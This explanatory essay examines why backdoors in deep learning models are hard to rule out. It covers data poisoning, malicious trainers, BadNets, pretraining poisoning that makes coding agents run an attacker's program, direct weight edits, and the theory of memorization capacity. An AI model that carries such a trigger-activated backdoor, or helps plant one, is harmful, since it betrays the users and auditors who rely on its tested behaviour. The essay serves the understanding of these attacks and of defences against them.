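# Why backdoors in deep learning are hard to rule out: outsourced training, untrusted data and the limits of certification

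## What a backdoor is and who can plant one

A backdoor in a machine learning model is behaviour that someone deliberately planted and that appears only when an input contains a secret feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its users expect. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers in 2017, and have since built them into models that handle speech, text and malware. Backdoors matter because few organisations train a large model entirely by themselves. Most rent computing power and expertise, download models that others have trained, or gather training data from sources they know little about.

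Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, illustrate the problem with a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount and decides whether to approve the loan. The bank tests the model on applications that it kept back from training, finds the promised accuracy, and starts using the model. But the company has planted a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount. It can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service, in which an applicant whom the bank would have refused asks for, say, 20,013 instead of 20,000 and gets the loan. The bank's test was very unlikely to catch this because it used ordinary applications, and the altered ones almost never occur among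 them.

In this case, the backdoor is the planted rule that leads to approval, and the trigger is whatever activates it, here the altered digits. In the simplest attacks, the trigger is one fixed pattern that works on every input. Goldwasser and colleagues give a broader formal definition, in which the dishonest training procedure returns a model and a key. A second procedure takes any input and the key and returns a nearby input on which the model gives the opposite answer. The change may therefore differ from one applicant to the next.

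Clean accuracy is the share of applications without the trigger that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of applications with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. The bank can measure clean accuracy but not attack success, because it does not know the trigger. Researchers such as Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, also report how much lower clean accuracy is in a backdoored model than in one trained on clean data. A bank that outsourced the training has no cleanly trained model to compare with.

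Now suppose the company is honest but buys past loan records from a broker, who has secretly added records of bad-risk loans with amounts ending in 13, each labelled "approve". This is poisoning, which means planting behaviour in a model by adding or altering training examples, without other control over training. The poison fraction is the share of training examples that the attacker controls, so 1,000 such records in a set of 100,000 make 1%. Abad and colleagues explain that a small fraction makes the backdoor harder to embed but easier to hide, while a large one strengthens it but may worsen the model's performance on ordinary inputs. The attacks they tabulate use fractions from 0.5% to 50%.

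Poisoning is older than backdoors. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency (NIST, 2025) traces the first known case to 2006, when the target was software that generated signatures for computer worms. Those early attacks aimed to make a model worse overall, which anyone who monitors accuracy will usually notice, whereas a backdoor leaves accuracy unchanged.

### Errors, adversarial examples and backdoors

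A loan classifier that wrongly refuses self-employed people with irregular incomes makes an ordinary error. The error may be serious, but nobody intended it, and a test set with enough such applicants will expose it.

Adversarial examples are more closely related to backdoors. An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified, often imperceptibly, so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. The attacker exploits an existing weakness in the model and does not interfere with training. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that such a modification usually has to suit one particular input and depends on the model, whereas a backdoor attacker picks a convenient trigger in advance and can use it on any input.

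The backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues construct differ from natural adversarial examples in further ways. Anyone may find a natural adversarial example by chance, but using one of these backdoors requires a secret key. A dishonest trainer can plant one even when the honest training method guarantees a model without adversarial examples. The backdoor also requires a much smaller change to the input. For an input made of d numbers, a natural adversarial example needs a change of roughly the square root of d, while the backdoor needs only d raised to some small power. If d is 10,000 and the power is 0.1, then ignoring constants, the change is about 100 for the natural adversarial example and about 2.5 for the backdoor.

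The boundary is less firm than these contrasts suggest. Some perturbations work on nearly every input to a clean model. Gao and colleagues liken them to a "ghost" backdoor, though the attacker cannot choose what they look like and they usually succeed less often. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues looked for natural counterparts of 20 kinds of planted backdoor in 56 models downloaded from the internet. They found 315, while scanners that other researchers had designed for planted backdoors found at most 65.

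*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) builds an attack on the same observation. Any network that tells two classes apart must contain internal directions that separate them, and an attacker can pick one of these directions and amplify it in the weights of a single layer. The attacker still has to alter the model, but does not have to create the direction.

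"Planted" therefore describes a model's history, and two models with the same weakness may differ only in whether anybody intended it. NIST cites a related result by Khaddaj and colleagues that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features in the data without further assumptions about the attack. The bank's loss is the same either way, but the difference matters a lot to an auditor, because evidence that nobody tampered with a model doesn't show that it will behave well.

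### Three attackers

Whether someone can plant a backdoor depends on which parts of the training process they control. A data supplier contributes only some of the training examples. In the loan case this is the broker, who never sees the training code or the finished model. Some data suppliers do not even control the labels. In NIST's example of malware classification, an attacker can submit files, but someone else's anti-virus tools label them.

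A trainer has far more power than the broker, because it controls the data, the code, the random numbers used in training and the weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) that the user receives. It can poison the data, as the broker did, and can also write weights in by hand. But it usually cannot see the bank's held-out applications, and it cannot change the architecture (the number, size and arrangement of the network's layers) if the bank has fixed it.

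A distributor comes in later still and controls only the finished weights. Gao and colleagues describe the typical case, in which the attacker downloads a popular clean model, manipulates it and republishes it for others to build on. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) cites one such attack in which the attacker has no access to the training data.

Real cases do not always fit under just one of these headings. Gao and colleagues distinguish six points of entry, including tampering with the public software libraries that most trainers use. Someone who tampers with a library has part of a trainer's power without dealing with the bank. Whoever plants the backdoor, someone must later present the trigger. In the loan case, the customer of the profile-cleaning service does this. In NIST's taxonomy, backdoor attacks are the only kind that requires control over both the training data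 and the inputs at the time of use.

What an auditor can achieve depends heavily on which of these attackers planted the backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a backdoor whose trigger condition enters training only through the examples' labels. Installing such a backdoor is the same task as learning its trigger condition, so an auditor who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, both triggered and untriggered, can reconstruct the condition by repeating the attacker's procedure. The proof assumes the auditor already has those examples, and obtaining them may be the hard part.

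The theoretical results are less encouraging when the attacker is the trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for certain simple networks and under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor will detect. The trainer can do this while running the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, by tampering only with the random numbers. A bank that distrusts its trainer therefore can't rely on positive results about poisoned data. Auditing can still detect poisoned data, however, because the impossibility result applies to malicious trainers.

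### BadNets

NIST lists *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), from New York University, as the first backdoor poisoning attack. The researchers first considered an attacker who could choose the architecture. That attacker could use one network for the real task, a second to detect the trigger, and a final layer to switch to the attacker's answer whenever the second network detected it. But the user normally specifies the architecture, so the researchers tested whether an ordinary network could do both jobs if the attacker chose its weights.

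The experimenters began with MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and a small network that classified 99.5% of them correctly. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They added marked copies of some training images with false labels and retrained the network. For the single pixel, they tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of marked images. In a harder version, the network had to label every marked digit as the next digit up, and the failure rate was 0.56%. The attack still worked when marked images made up only 10% of the training set. In some runs, the experimenters also had to adjust settings such as the step size before training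 converged, which a trainer can do but a data supplier cannot.

The second test used photographs of American traffic signs and a larger detection network. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored network classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs carrying a trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3% with the yellow square, 87.1% with the bomb and 90.2% with the flower, against 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

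Finally, the researchers tested what happens when a user downloads the backdoored American network and retrains its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs marked with the trigger. A network retrained the same way from a clean American one scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so part of the backdoor's effect survived retraining. The researchers also found groups of neurons in the backdoored American network that became active only when the trigger was present. When they multiplied the input weights of those neurons by 20 before handing the model over, accuracy on marked signs fell to 45.1%. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%, which a careful user might notice. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract refers to this strengthened version.

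### Terms from learning theory and cryptography

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a model and see the outputs. An auditor with white-box access can also see the full architecture and all the weights. Here, as in Goldwasser and colleagues, these terms describe the auditor's access, although much of the security literature uses them for what the attacker knows.

The VC dimension measures the capacity of a class of models as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three suitably placed points into two groups in all eight ways, but no arrangement of four points allows all sixteen, so the lines have a VC dimension of three. The higher the VC dimension, the more examples a learner may need before its performance on them is a good guide to its performance on new cases.

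A backdoor is undetectable, in the strict sense, if backdoored models are computationally indistinguishable from honestly trained ones, meaning that no feasible computation can tell them apart. More exactly, any polynomial-time algorithm that takes a model and answers yes or no must answer yes with almost the same probability for both kinds. The difference must be negligible, shrinking faster than 1 divided by any polynomial as the problem grows. The definition has a black-box and a white-box version, depending on the auditor's access to the model. One construction meets the black-box definition by hiding a digital signature check in the model, so that only the holder of the signing key can make a working trigger.

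### The root-cause argument

Backdoors keep turning up in different kinds of models. The usual explanation is that they result from conditions common to most deep learning. This explanation rests on three claims, some better supported than others.

One reason backdoors are hard to rule out is that users hand over training, or take in data and models, without being able to check what the other party did. *Backdoor Learning*, a 2020 survey, mainly warns that users who rely on third parties for convenience lose control of the training stage, and that an attack may enter at any step of it.

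Another is that the model has spare capacity. Liu and colleagues reason that a network must have had spare capacity if it can learn to misbehave on triggered inputs while still behaving correctly on clean ones. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes the attacker as exploiting the "excessive learning ability" of an over-parameterised model, one with more adjustable weights than it needs to fit its training data. Inferring spare capacity from the attack's success establishes that it existed, but not how much a backdoor needs or whether a smaller model would have been safe. Later theory replaces this loose notion with a quantity called memorization capacity, the number of unrelated sets of inputs that a class of models can label arbitrarily while staying correct on ordinary data.

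The remaining claim is that a trained model is opaque, in that neither its test scores nor its weights reveal everything it will do. Gu and colleagues already attributed the stealth of their attack to the difficulty of explaining how a network behaves. The weak form of the claim is that present tools cannot interpret a network well enough, though better tools might. The strong form, which requires a proof, is that no efficient method could ever find certain backdoors, even with access to every weight.

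## Where the training pipeline depends on parties the user cannot check

The bank in the loan example dealt with one outside company and one data broker. A large language model involves many more parties. Its developer gathers text from the web, buys labels, trains on rented machines with other people's software, and publishes a checkpoint (a saved file of the model's weights). Others then fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples), compress it and host it for customers. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that only a few organisations carry out pretraining, the first and most expensive round of training. Everyone further down the chain starts from a checkpoint that one of them produced.

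People who run AI agents on their own hardware often skip the original release of a model and download a version that a third party has compressed, fine-tuned or merged with another model (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, *Lazare, veni foras*, 2026).

### Text and images from the web

Anyone who can publish a web page can try to get it into the pretraining data. The developer can keep a dated copy of what it downloaded, but nobody reads billions of pages, and the developer can't tell from a copy why the author wrote a page.

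Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an outsider could have cheaply taken control of part of a well-known dataset. Publishers released large image datasets as lists of web addresses, and each user downloaded the images later. Some of the domains had since expired, so anyone could buy them and serve different images from the listed addresses. In 2022, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets for $60. That is about 40,000 images in the smaller dataset, which has 400 million.

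The same study described an attack on Wikipedia, whose text reaches model developers through periodic snapshots. An attacker who can predict when the snapshot will reach an article can edit the article just beforehand, and the snapshot preserves the edit even if other editors undo it minutes later. The researchers estimated that such edits could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents if nobody took countermeasures. They suggested that Wikipedia vary the timing of its snapshots, and that dataset publishers list a hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Hashes stop a later owner of a domain from swapping the images, but they don't help if an image was malicious when the publisher first collected it.

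The risk from poisoned web text was less clear for a developer that pretrains on it but does all later training on private, carefully chosen data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a company's name in a file path, which would appear naturally on that company's machines.

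With this trigger, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. This measure favours the attacker, since an average success rate as low as 8% per try could produce the 92.7% figure. The researchers defend it by arguing that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. A rare string that the attacker had to slip into text the agent would read worked far less well, at 10.5%.

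Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean one. The attacker did not need to know anything about the model, the rest of the data or the later training. The attack sometimes worked on the largest model even when poison made up only 0.0005% of the corpus, about as much text as a few novels. However, the experimenters put the poison into the corpus themselves, so they did not test whether it would get past a developer's crawler and filters. The 2023 study had shown that outsiders could place content in a dataset, but it did not test how that content would affect a finished agent.

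### Labels and feedback

Many kinds of training require a label, ranking or quality score for each example. Human annotators or automated systems supply these by following written instructions, and the annotators, the systems and whoever wrote the instructions can each bias the result. The buyer's main check is to relabel a random sample. Suppose the bank relabels 200 of the broker's 100,000 loan records, of which 1,000 carry the planted ending. The sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of those 1,000, but a single bad loan marked "approve" looks like a clerk's mistake. If the broker had planted the ending in only 100 records, the sample would miss all of them about four times in five.

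People who use a model may also supply training data. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how companies record requests, ratings and edits from deployed systems and train on them. A stranger with an account can therefore contribute examples to the next version.

A trainer can save a fixed, numbered version of a dataset so that an auditor can later check which examples it contained. This does not show whether any of those examples were poisoned. Banerjee, writing for the policy institute IAPS, notes that poisoned examples can compromise a model while leaving "no obvious fingerprints" in it.

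Even when someone finds bad data, its effects are hard to trace. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion images with captions. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. But as Cesarano and Monperrus recount, no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it, so nobody could list them all. Someone who found data planted in a popular dataset to create a backdoor would face the same difficulty.

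### Rented machines and borrowed software

Whoever runs the training machines can do anything a trainer can, while the customer receives only a checkpoint and perhaps a log of settings and results. That log comes from the party whose honesty is in question, and nobody can regenerate it by repeating the training, the way an engineer can in principle regenerate a software build log by repeating the build.

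Even an honest trainer relies on code written by strangers. To measure this reliance, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference set of 48 open-source projects that together cover the work from data collection to hosting, each with documented use in production. The projects declare 4,664 packages as dependencies, and indirect dependencies bring the total to 11,508. The code comes to about 392 million lines. For every line in the 48 projects themselves, nearly four more come from packages that the operator never chose. The set illustrates a typical system and is not a survey of what companies run. The counts are also too low, because they omit the indirect dependencies of components written in C and C++.

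Many of these components serve several stages. Companies often train and host models inside the same prebuilt software image from a chipmaker, so one update to the image affects both training and hosting. An attacker who compromises a shared component can reach data, training and hosting without touching anything specific to AI.

### Downloaded checkpoints

Someone who downloads a checkpoint can run any test on it but cannot see how its publisher made it. Research that Cesarano and Monperrus cite found that on Hugging Face, the main public hub for models, information about a model's origins is often incomplete and rarely signed.

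Backdoors can now do more damage because many of these models work as coding agents, which read and edit a developer's files and run commands. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who fine-tunes an open model, publishes it and has no further influence over it. The attacker cannot choose who downloads the model or which harness (the program that executes the model's commands) they use. The trigger can be in anything the agent reads while working, and the harness executes the resulting command like any other.

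Syros and colleagues, from Microsoft and Northeastern University, tested two open models, three harnesses and three attacks, one each on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the user's system. The highest attack success rate was 96.2%. Some of the backdoored models scored higher than the clean original on standard benchmarks, which gives people a reason to choose them. The team adds that there is no established way to certify that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors.

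A backdoor can be triggered by the context of a task rather than a secret word. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes a backdoored open model that repaired security flaws correctly in ordinary projects. When the code came from the Linux kernel, the model also inserted an extra line that printed a harmless message. It identified the kernel from file paths and coding style, so a search for suspicious words would find nothing. The author calls making such a model "very simple", whereas Syros and colleagues conclude that coding agents take more effort to backdoor than chat models do. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement, because AISLE's model had to repair a piece of code, while the agents in the other study had to complete long sequences of actions.

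All of these attacks work through training, but an attacker can also edit the weights directly. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin did this to image classifiers for four standard datasets in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They needed write access to the weights and a few images similar to the training data, but not the training data itself. The attack success rate was at least 96%, and accuracy on clean images fell by about 3% at most. They argued that no defence could be complete, because an attacker who knows the defence can adapt the edit to it.

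Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft extended direct weight editing to language-model agents in November 2026. An AI agent, Claude Code, had come up with the core idea that February. The attacker needs write access to the stored weights but no control over the victim's harness or instructions, and the edit takes much less computing power than fine-tuning. By editing seven neurons in an agent model with 8 billion weights, the team made it issue the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of triggered test sessions and in none of the clean ones. The abstract describes two larger models as equally vulnerable, but for one of them, Qwen3.6-27B, the paper reports success rates of 51.0% when the team prepared the edit with 23 example sessions and 83.7% with about 2,400.

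Training a model in-house does not remove the risk, because a developer's own employees may have the access that this attack requires. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Microsoft's warning that an outsider could also get that access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system.

These edits can leave traces. Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build a detector, which flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints and 9.7% of unedited ones without seeing the original weights. On a hub where one checkpoint in a thousand had such a backdoor, it would raise roughly a hundred false alarms for every backdoored checkpoint it caught. Comparing a checkpoint with the original works better, because ordinary fine-tuning shifts many weights slightly while these edits change a few by a lot, but it requires an original that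 the user has reason to trust.

### Fine-tuning sets, conversion and hosting

A company that starts from a sound checkpoint can still introduce a backdoor through the examples it uses for fine-tuning. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets, like poisoned checkpoints, can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. The company can inspect the examples it buys, but this inspection has the same limits as the bank's spot check.

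A corrupted checkpoint can also harm the company that fine-tunes it. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites research in which a corrupted pretrained model let an attacker steal the data later used to fine-tune it. It also cites work on adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights that people share and combine. A backdoored adapter can spread as users merge it into other models and upload the results.

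Engineers often convert a model before hosting it, for instance by storing each weight with less precision to save memory. Whoever does the conversion could substitute different weights. The customer can't detect this by comparing hashes with the original release, because an honest conversion changes the hash too. Conversion is still much easier to check than training. It usually gives the same output from the same input, so anyone with the original file and the same software can repeat it and compare the results.

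Customers who reach a model through an online service have no model file to check, and the host can send their requests to a different version by changing a setting. Cesarano and Monperrus cite an older case in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within three months. Customers had no public list of changes and no way to go back to the earlier version. Nothing suggests a backdoor in that case, but a malicious change would have been no more visible to customers.

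### Why a valid signature is not enough

Software companies protect their products with hashes and digital signatures. A signature ties a file's hash to the holder of a secret key, so anyone can confirm that the key holder signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. Some producers add an attestation, a signed statement of how they made the file.

Suppose an attacker breaks into a reputable trainer's machines and plants a backdoor during training. The trainer, unaware of this, signs the checkpoint and attests that it used the approved data and code. Every check the user makes will succeed, because the backdoor was already in the file when the trainer signed it and the file has not changed since.

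For ordinary software, reproducible builds help protect against this kind of attack. The developer sets up the build so that the same source code and tools always produce a bit-for-bit identical program. An outsider can then rebuild the program and detect tampering by comparing its hash with that of the distributed copy.

Cesarano and Monperrus explain why an outsider cannot check a large model by repeating its training and comparing the weights. Training spreads the work over many processors, which may finish in a different order each time, and computer arithmetic gives slightly different results when the order of additions changes. These differences compound over millions of steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines end with different weights even if nobody cheated. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the training anyway, and developers often keep the data secret.

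Attestation frameworks such as SLSA, which sets graded standards for documenting and protecting a build, shift the user's trust from the file to whoever vouches for it, but an intruder who controls that party can still issue valid attestations. In a similar attack on ordinary code in June 2026, according to the security company NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, attackers hijacked publishing credentials and used them to release malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages with SLSA signatures. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, concludes that signatures, hashes and attestations improve transparency but do not by themselves establish that a system behaves safely.

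Signing is still worthwhile because it lets users detect whether a distributor has altered a checkpoint after release, provided that they get the developer's key from a trustworthy source and run the original file. It also gives auditors a fixed reference for spotting later edits. Cesarano and Monperrus propose using hashes to check every repeatable step, such as data preparation and conversion, so that only the training itself depends on attestation. This would narrow the problem considerably, but a trainer who tampers only with the random numbers could still attest truthfully to the data and the code.

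### Attacks found in the wild

Researchers carried out the attacks on training data and weights described above as demonstrations, while recorded criminal attacks have mostly targeted the software around models. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files from a backdoor the model has learned, and compares the learned backdoor to a conditional instruction.

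In February 2024, researchers disclosed about 100 models on Hugging Face that could run an attacker's code on any machine that loaded them. The hubs and their users have since adopted safer file formats and scanners. *Model-as-a-Trojan* objects that these defences protect users only while a model is loading. It also argues that no scanner could recognise a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor looks like any other ability until the trigger appears. This second claim is too strong, since Zeng and colleagues' detector caught most of the edits it was tested on. However, a scan for malicious code would miss those edits.

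Attackers have also targeted the packages and servers that AI systems use. Early in 2026, they used a compromised dependency to publish a malicious release of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway to language models. The release stole cloud credentials and other secrets. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI systems in which intruders stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency. In November, *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two malicious releases of a Microsoft package for building agents had stolen credentials for cloud and code-hosting services.

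None of these reports describes tampering with a model's weights. But if stolen credentials open the storage where a company keeps its models, they could give a thief the write access that an attack like the one by Zeng and colleagues requires.

The closest thing to a public case of a backdoored checkpoint is a 2023 demonstration by the company Mithril Security, which edited an open language model to give one chosen false answer and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the 2026 technique.

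The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because ordinary tests do not set off a backdoor and many scanners never examine a model's behaviour. A victim might also mistake a command triggered by a backdoor for an agent's error. But attackers may have had little need for backdoored weights so far. A malicious package can steal credentials as soon as someone installs or runs it, whereas a backdoored model does nothing malicious until its trigger appears.

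## Why a large model has room for a second behaviour

An attacker who can reach the training data still needs a model that can learn the planted rule without getting worse at its ordinary task. Liu and colleagues inferred that networks have spare capacity for this, but did not measure it. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) defined a kind of spare capacity that they could calculate for simple models. They proved that, in their setting, a backdoor is possible exactly when this capacity is above zero.

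### Patch functions and memorization capacity

In this setting, a learner sorts inputs into two classes, + and −. A fixed rule, the true classifier, gives the right label for every input. The learner has a set of candidate classifiers, including the true one, and picks whichever makes the fewest mistakes on the training set.

A patch function takes an input and returns a copy with the trigger added. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker adds a special character to spam emails and labels them "not spam". The trigger may be visible, but it must not change the true label of ordinary inputs. Spam with an extra character is still spam, so letting it through is an error.

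The attacker knows the true classifier and the distribution of ordinary data. It picks a patch function, a target label and a number of poisoned examples. It draws that many ordinary examples of the other class, patches them, gives them the target label and adds them to the training set. For the attack to succeed, some candidate classifier must fit all the clean and poisoned examples correctly. The classifier the learner chooses must also, with high probability, give the target label to nearly all new patched inputs, no matter how many clean examples the learner has.

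Memorization capacity measures how much the candidates can disagree with the true classifier without making mistakes on ordinary data. The learner can memorize k non-overlapping sets of inputs if, for each of the 2^k ways to label the sets + or −, some candidate gives every input its set's label and still agrees with the true classifier on ordinary data with probability 1. The memorization capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist. To decide whether a backdoor is possible, Manoj and Blum count only sets that a permitted patch function can produce from ordinary inputs of one class.

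If this capacity is at least k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger. If it is zero, no attack meets the conditions for success. Suppose that patched inputs made up 1% of ordinary data. A backdoored classifier would get nearly all of them wrong, so its error on ordinary data would stay near 1% however much clean data the learner collected. A successful attack can't leave this error, so patched inputs must have probability zero among ordinary data. Because the backdoored classifier labels them differently from the true classifier, they form a set that the learner can memorize, and the capacity is therefore at least one.

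Memorization capacity is at most the VC dimension, which other theorists have used to work out when a defence against backdoors is possible. If the candidates can memorize k sets, then taking one input from each set gives k points that they can label in every possible way, so k cannot exceed the VC dimension.

### A backdoor with two weights

The smallest example needs only two clean points, (1, 0) labelled + and (−1, 0) labelled −. The model multiplies each coordinate by its own weight, adds the results, and outputs + if the total is positive and − if it is negative. The trigger adds (0, 1) to an input, turning (1, 0) into (1, 1). The true classifier has weights (1, 0), so it ignores the second coordinate.

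| Input | True label | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), clean | + | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 0), clean | − | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1), with trigger | + | 1 | −1 |

The weights (1, −2) classify both clean points correctly and give the triggered point the wrong label. No test on clean points can distinguish the two models, because the second coordinate of a clean point is always zero, so its weight has no effect. In the loan example, the last two digits of the amount would be like this second coordinate if every ordinary applicant asked for a round sum.

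The memorization capacity here is exactly one. The first weight must be positive for the model to classify the clean points correctly, and since only the signs of the scores matter, we can set it to 1. As the second weight varies, the label of any point changes at most once, so two points can receive at most three of the four possible combinations of labels. The VC dimension of this class of models is two, because both weights are free when the model doesn't have to fit the clean points.

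### Many dimensions and few poisoned examples

The same construction works in any number of dimensions. Suppose a linear classifier takes inputs with d coordinates, but ordinary data lie in a subspace with only s dimensions. Manoj and Blum call such a classifier over-parameterised and prove that its memorization capacity is at least d − s. Any direction at right angles to the ordinary data can serve as the trigger, and the backdoored classifier is the true one plus a large weight along that direction.

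The attacker does not need to know which dimensions ordinary data use if there are enough spare ones. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to any small subspace. If ordinary data use 10 of 10,000 dimensions, a random trigger of length 1 typically has a component of length only about 0.03 in the subspace they use. The trigger won't change the true label of ordinary inputs if this component is smaller than their distance from the boundary between the classes. The proof therefore requires the total number of dimensions, d, to be larger than roughly s log s divided by the square of that distance, where s is the number of dimensions ordinary data use.

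An attacker needs the same number of poisoned examples however much clean data there is. The number grows in proportion to (V + log(1/δ))/ε, where V is the VC dimension, δ is the chance that the attack fails, and ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may not work. With a VC dimension of 100, a 1% chance of failure and a 95% attack success rate, this comes to about 2,100 examples, ignoring constants. That is about 2% of a training set with 100,000 clean examples, but 0.002% of one with 100 million. So even if a user knows that only a tiny fraction of the training data is poisoned, they can't conclude that the model is safe.

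Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, object that this number can still be very large. They prove that a single poisoned example is enough if it is big enough. The attacker does not need to see any of the clean examples, but must know how many there are, how large they can be and how the learner trains. For one common kind of linear classifier, the length r of the poisoned example must satisfy

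r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

Here n is the number of clean examples and R is the greatest length any of them can have. τ limits how closely the poisoned example may align with any clean one, and a value of 0 means they are at right angles. C sets how heavily the learner counts training errors relative to a penalty on large weights. If n is 10,000 and τ is 0.05, the poisoned example must be about 500 times as long as the longest clean one. If τ is 0, n drops out and the formula requires only a length above 1/√C. In that case, the poisoned linear model also behaves exactly like the clean one on ordinary inputs.

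On real datasets, Peinemann and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate with poisoned examples much shorter than their worst-case bounds require. They did not study whether a defender would notice the poisoned example, and a simple check for extreme values might catch one that is far longer than the rest.

### Where the attack fails

Manoj and Blum prove that linear classifiers whose boundaries pass through the origin have no memorization capacity when ordinary data are spread over a whole convex region, such as a disc. Any boundary other than the correct one would mislabel part of the region, and therefore some ordinary data.

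This protection is weaker than it sounds. If the data cover the disc evenly, tilting the boundary by one degree mislabels two thin wedges containing about 0.56% of the data in total. An attacker could choose a trigger that moves inputs into one of these wedges and poison 1% of the training set. The learner would then make fewer training mistakes with the tilted boundary than with the true one, so the backdoor would work and reduce accuracy by only about half a percentage point. But if the learner gathers more clean data and the attacker adds no more poison, the clean examples in the wedges will eventually outnumber the poisoned ones and the attack will fail. Extra clean data does not help in this way when the capacity is above zero.

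Limiting the size of the weights can also expose an attack. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest clean point when the boundary is as far from the clean data as possible. Suppose the learner requires a score of at least 1 for every + example and at most −1 for every − example, and caps the length of the weight vector at 1 divided by the margin. Manoj and Blum prove that if the trigger is no longer than the margin, no permitted weights can fit all the examples once there are enough clean and poisoned ones.

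In the two-dimensional example, the margin is 1, so the weight vector can have length at most 1. The weights (1, −2) have length √5, about 2.24, and no shorter vector gives all three points the required scores. The learner is left with the true weights (1, 0) and a training error it cannot remove, which is a sign that something is wrong with the data.

The proof assumes that clean data can be separated perfectly, so any remaining error is suspicious. But the bank's loan records would contain honest mistakes, so the bank would expect some training error even without an attack. The learner must also know the margin. If the trigger in the example were ten units long, weights of (1, −0.2), with a length of only 1.02, would fit the poison. A learner that set its cap on that length slightly too high would miss the attack. The attack by Peinemann and colleagues exploits the same weakness with long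 poisoned examples, so it can succeed against models trained with a penalty on large weights.

### Removing poison and learning despite it

A defender can try to delete the poisoned examples before training, or look for a training method that produces a sound model even with them present. Manoj and Blum show that, under certain assumptions, a solution to either problem gives a solution to the other.

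Both problems involve the robust error, which counts a classifier as wrong on an example if any permitted trigger could make it give the wrong label. If at most a third of the training set is poison, and a filter can remove enough of it while deleting very few clean examples, the learner can minimise the robust error on the remaining data and get a classifier that resists every permitted trigger.

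For the other direction, suppose a training method gives a robust classifier even when up to a third of its data is poisoned. A defender can use it to filter a dataset in which up to a sixth of the examples are poisoned. The defender randomly splits the data in half, trains a classifier on each half, and uses each classifier to label the half it was not trained on. The defender then deletes every example whose given label differs from the classifier's label. The trigger has little effect on a robust classifier, so its labels differ from most of the poisoned labels and few of the clean ones. The gap between a third and a sixth comes from the method of proof and is one reason to call the equivalence approximate.

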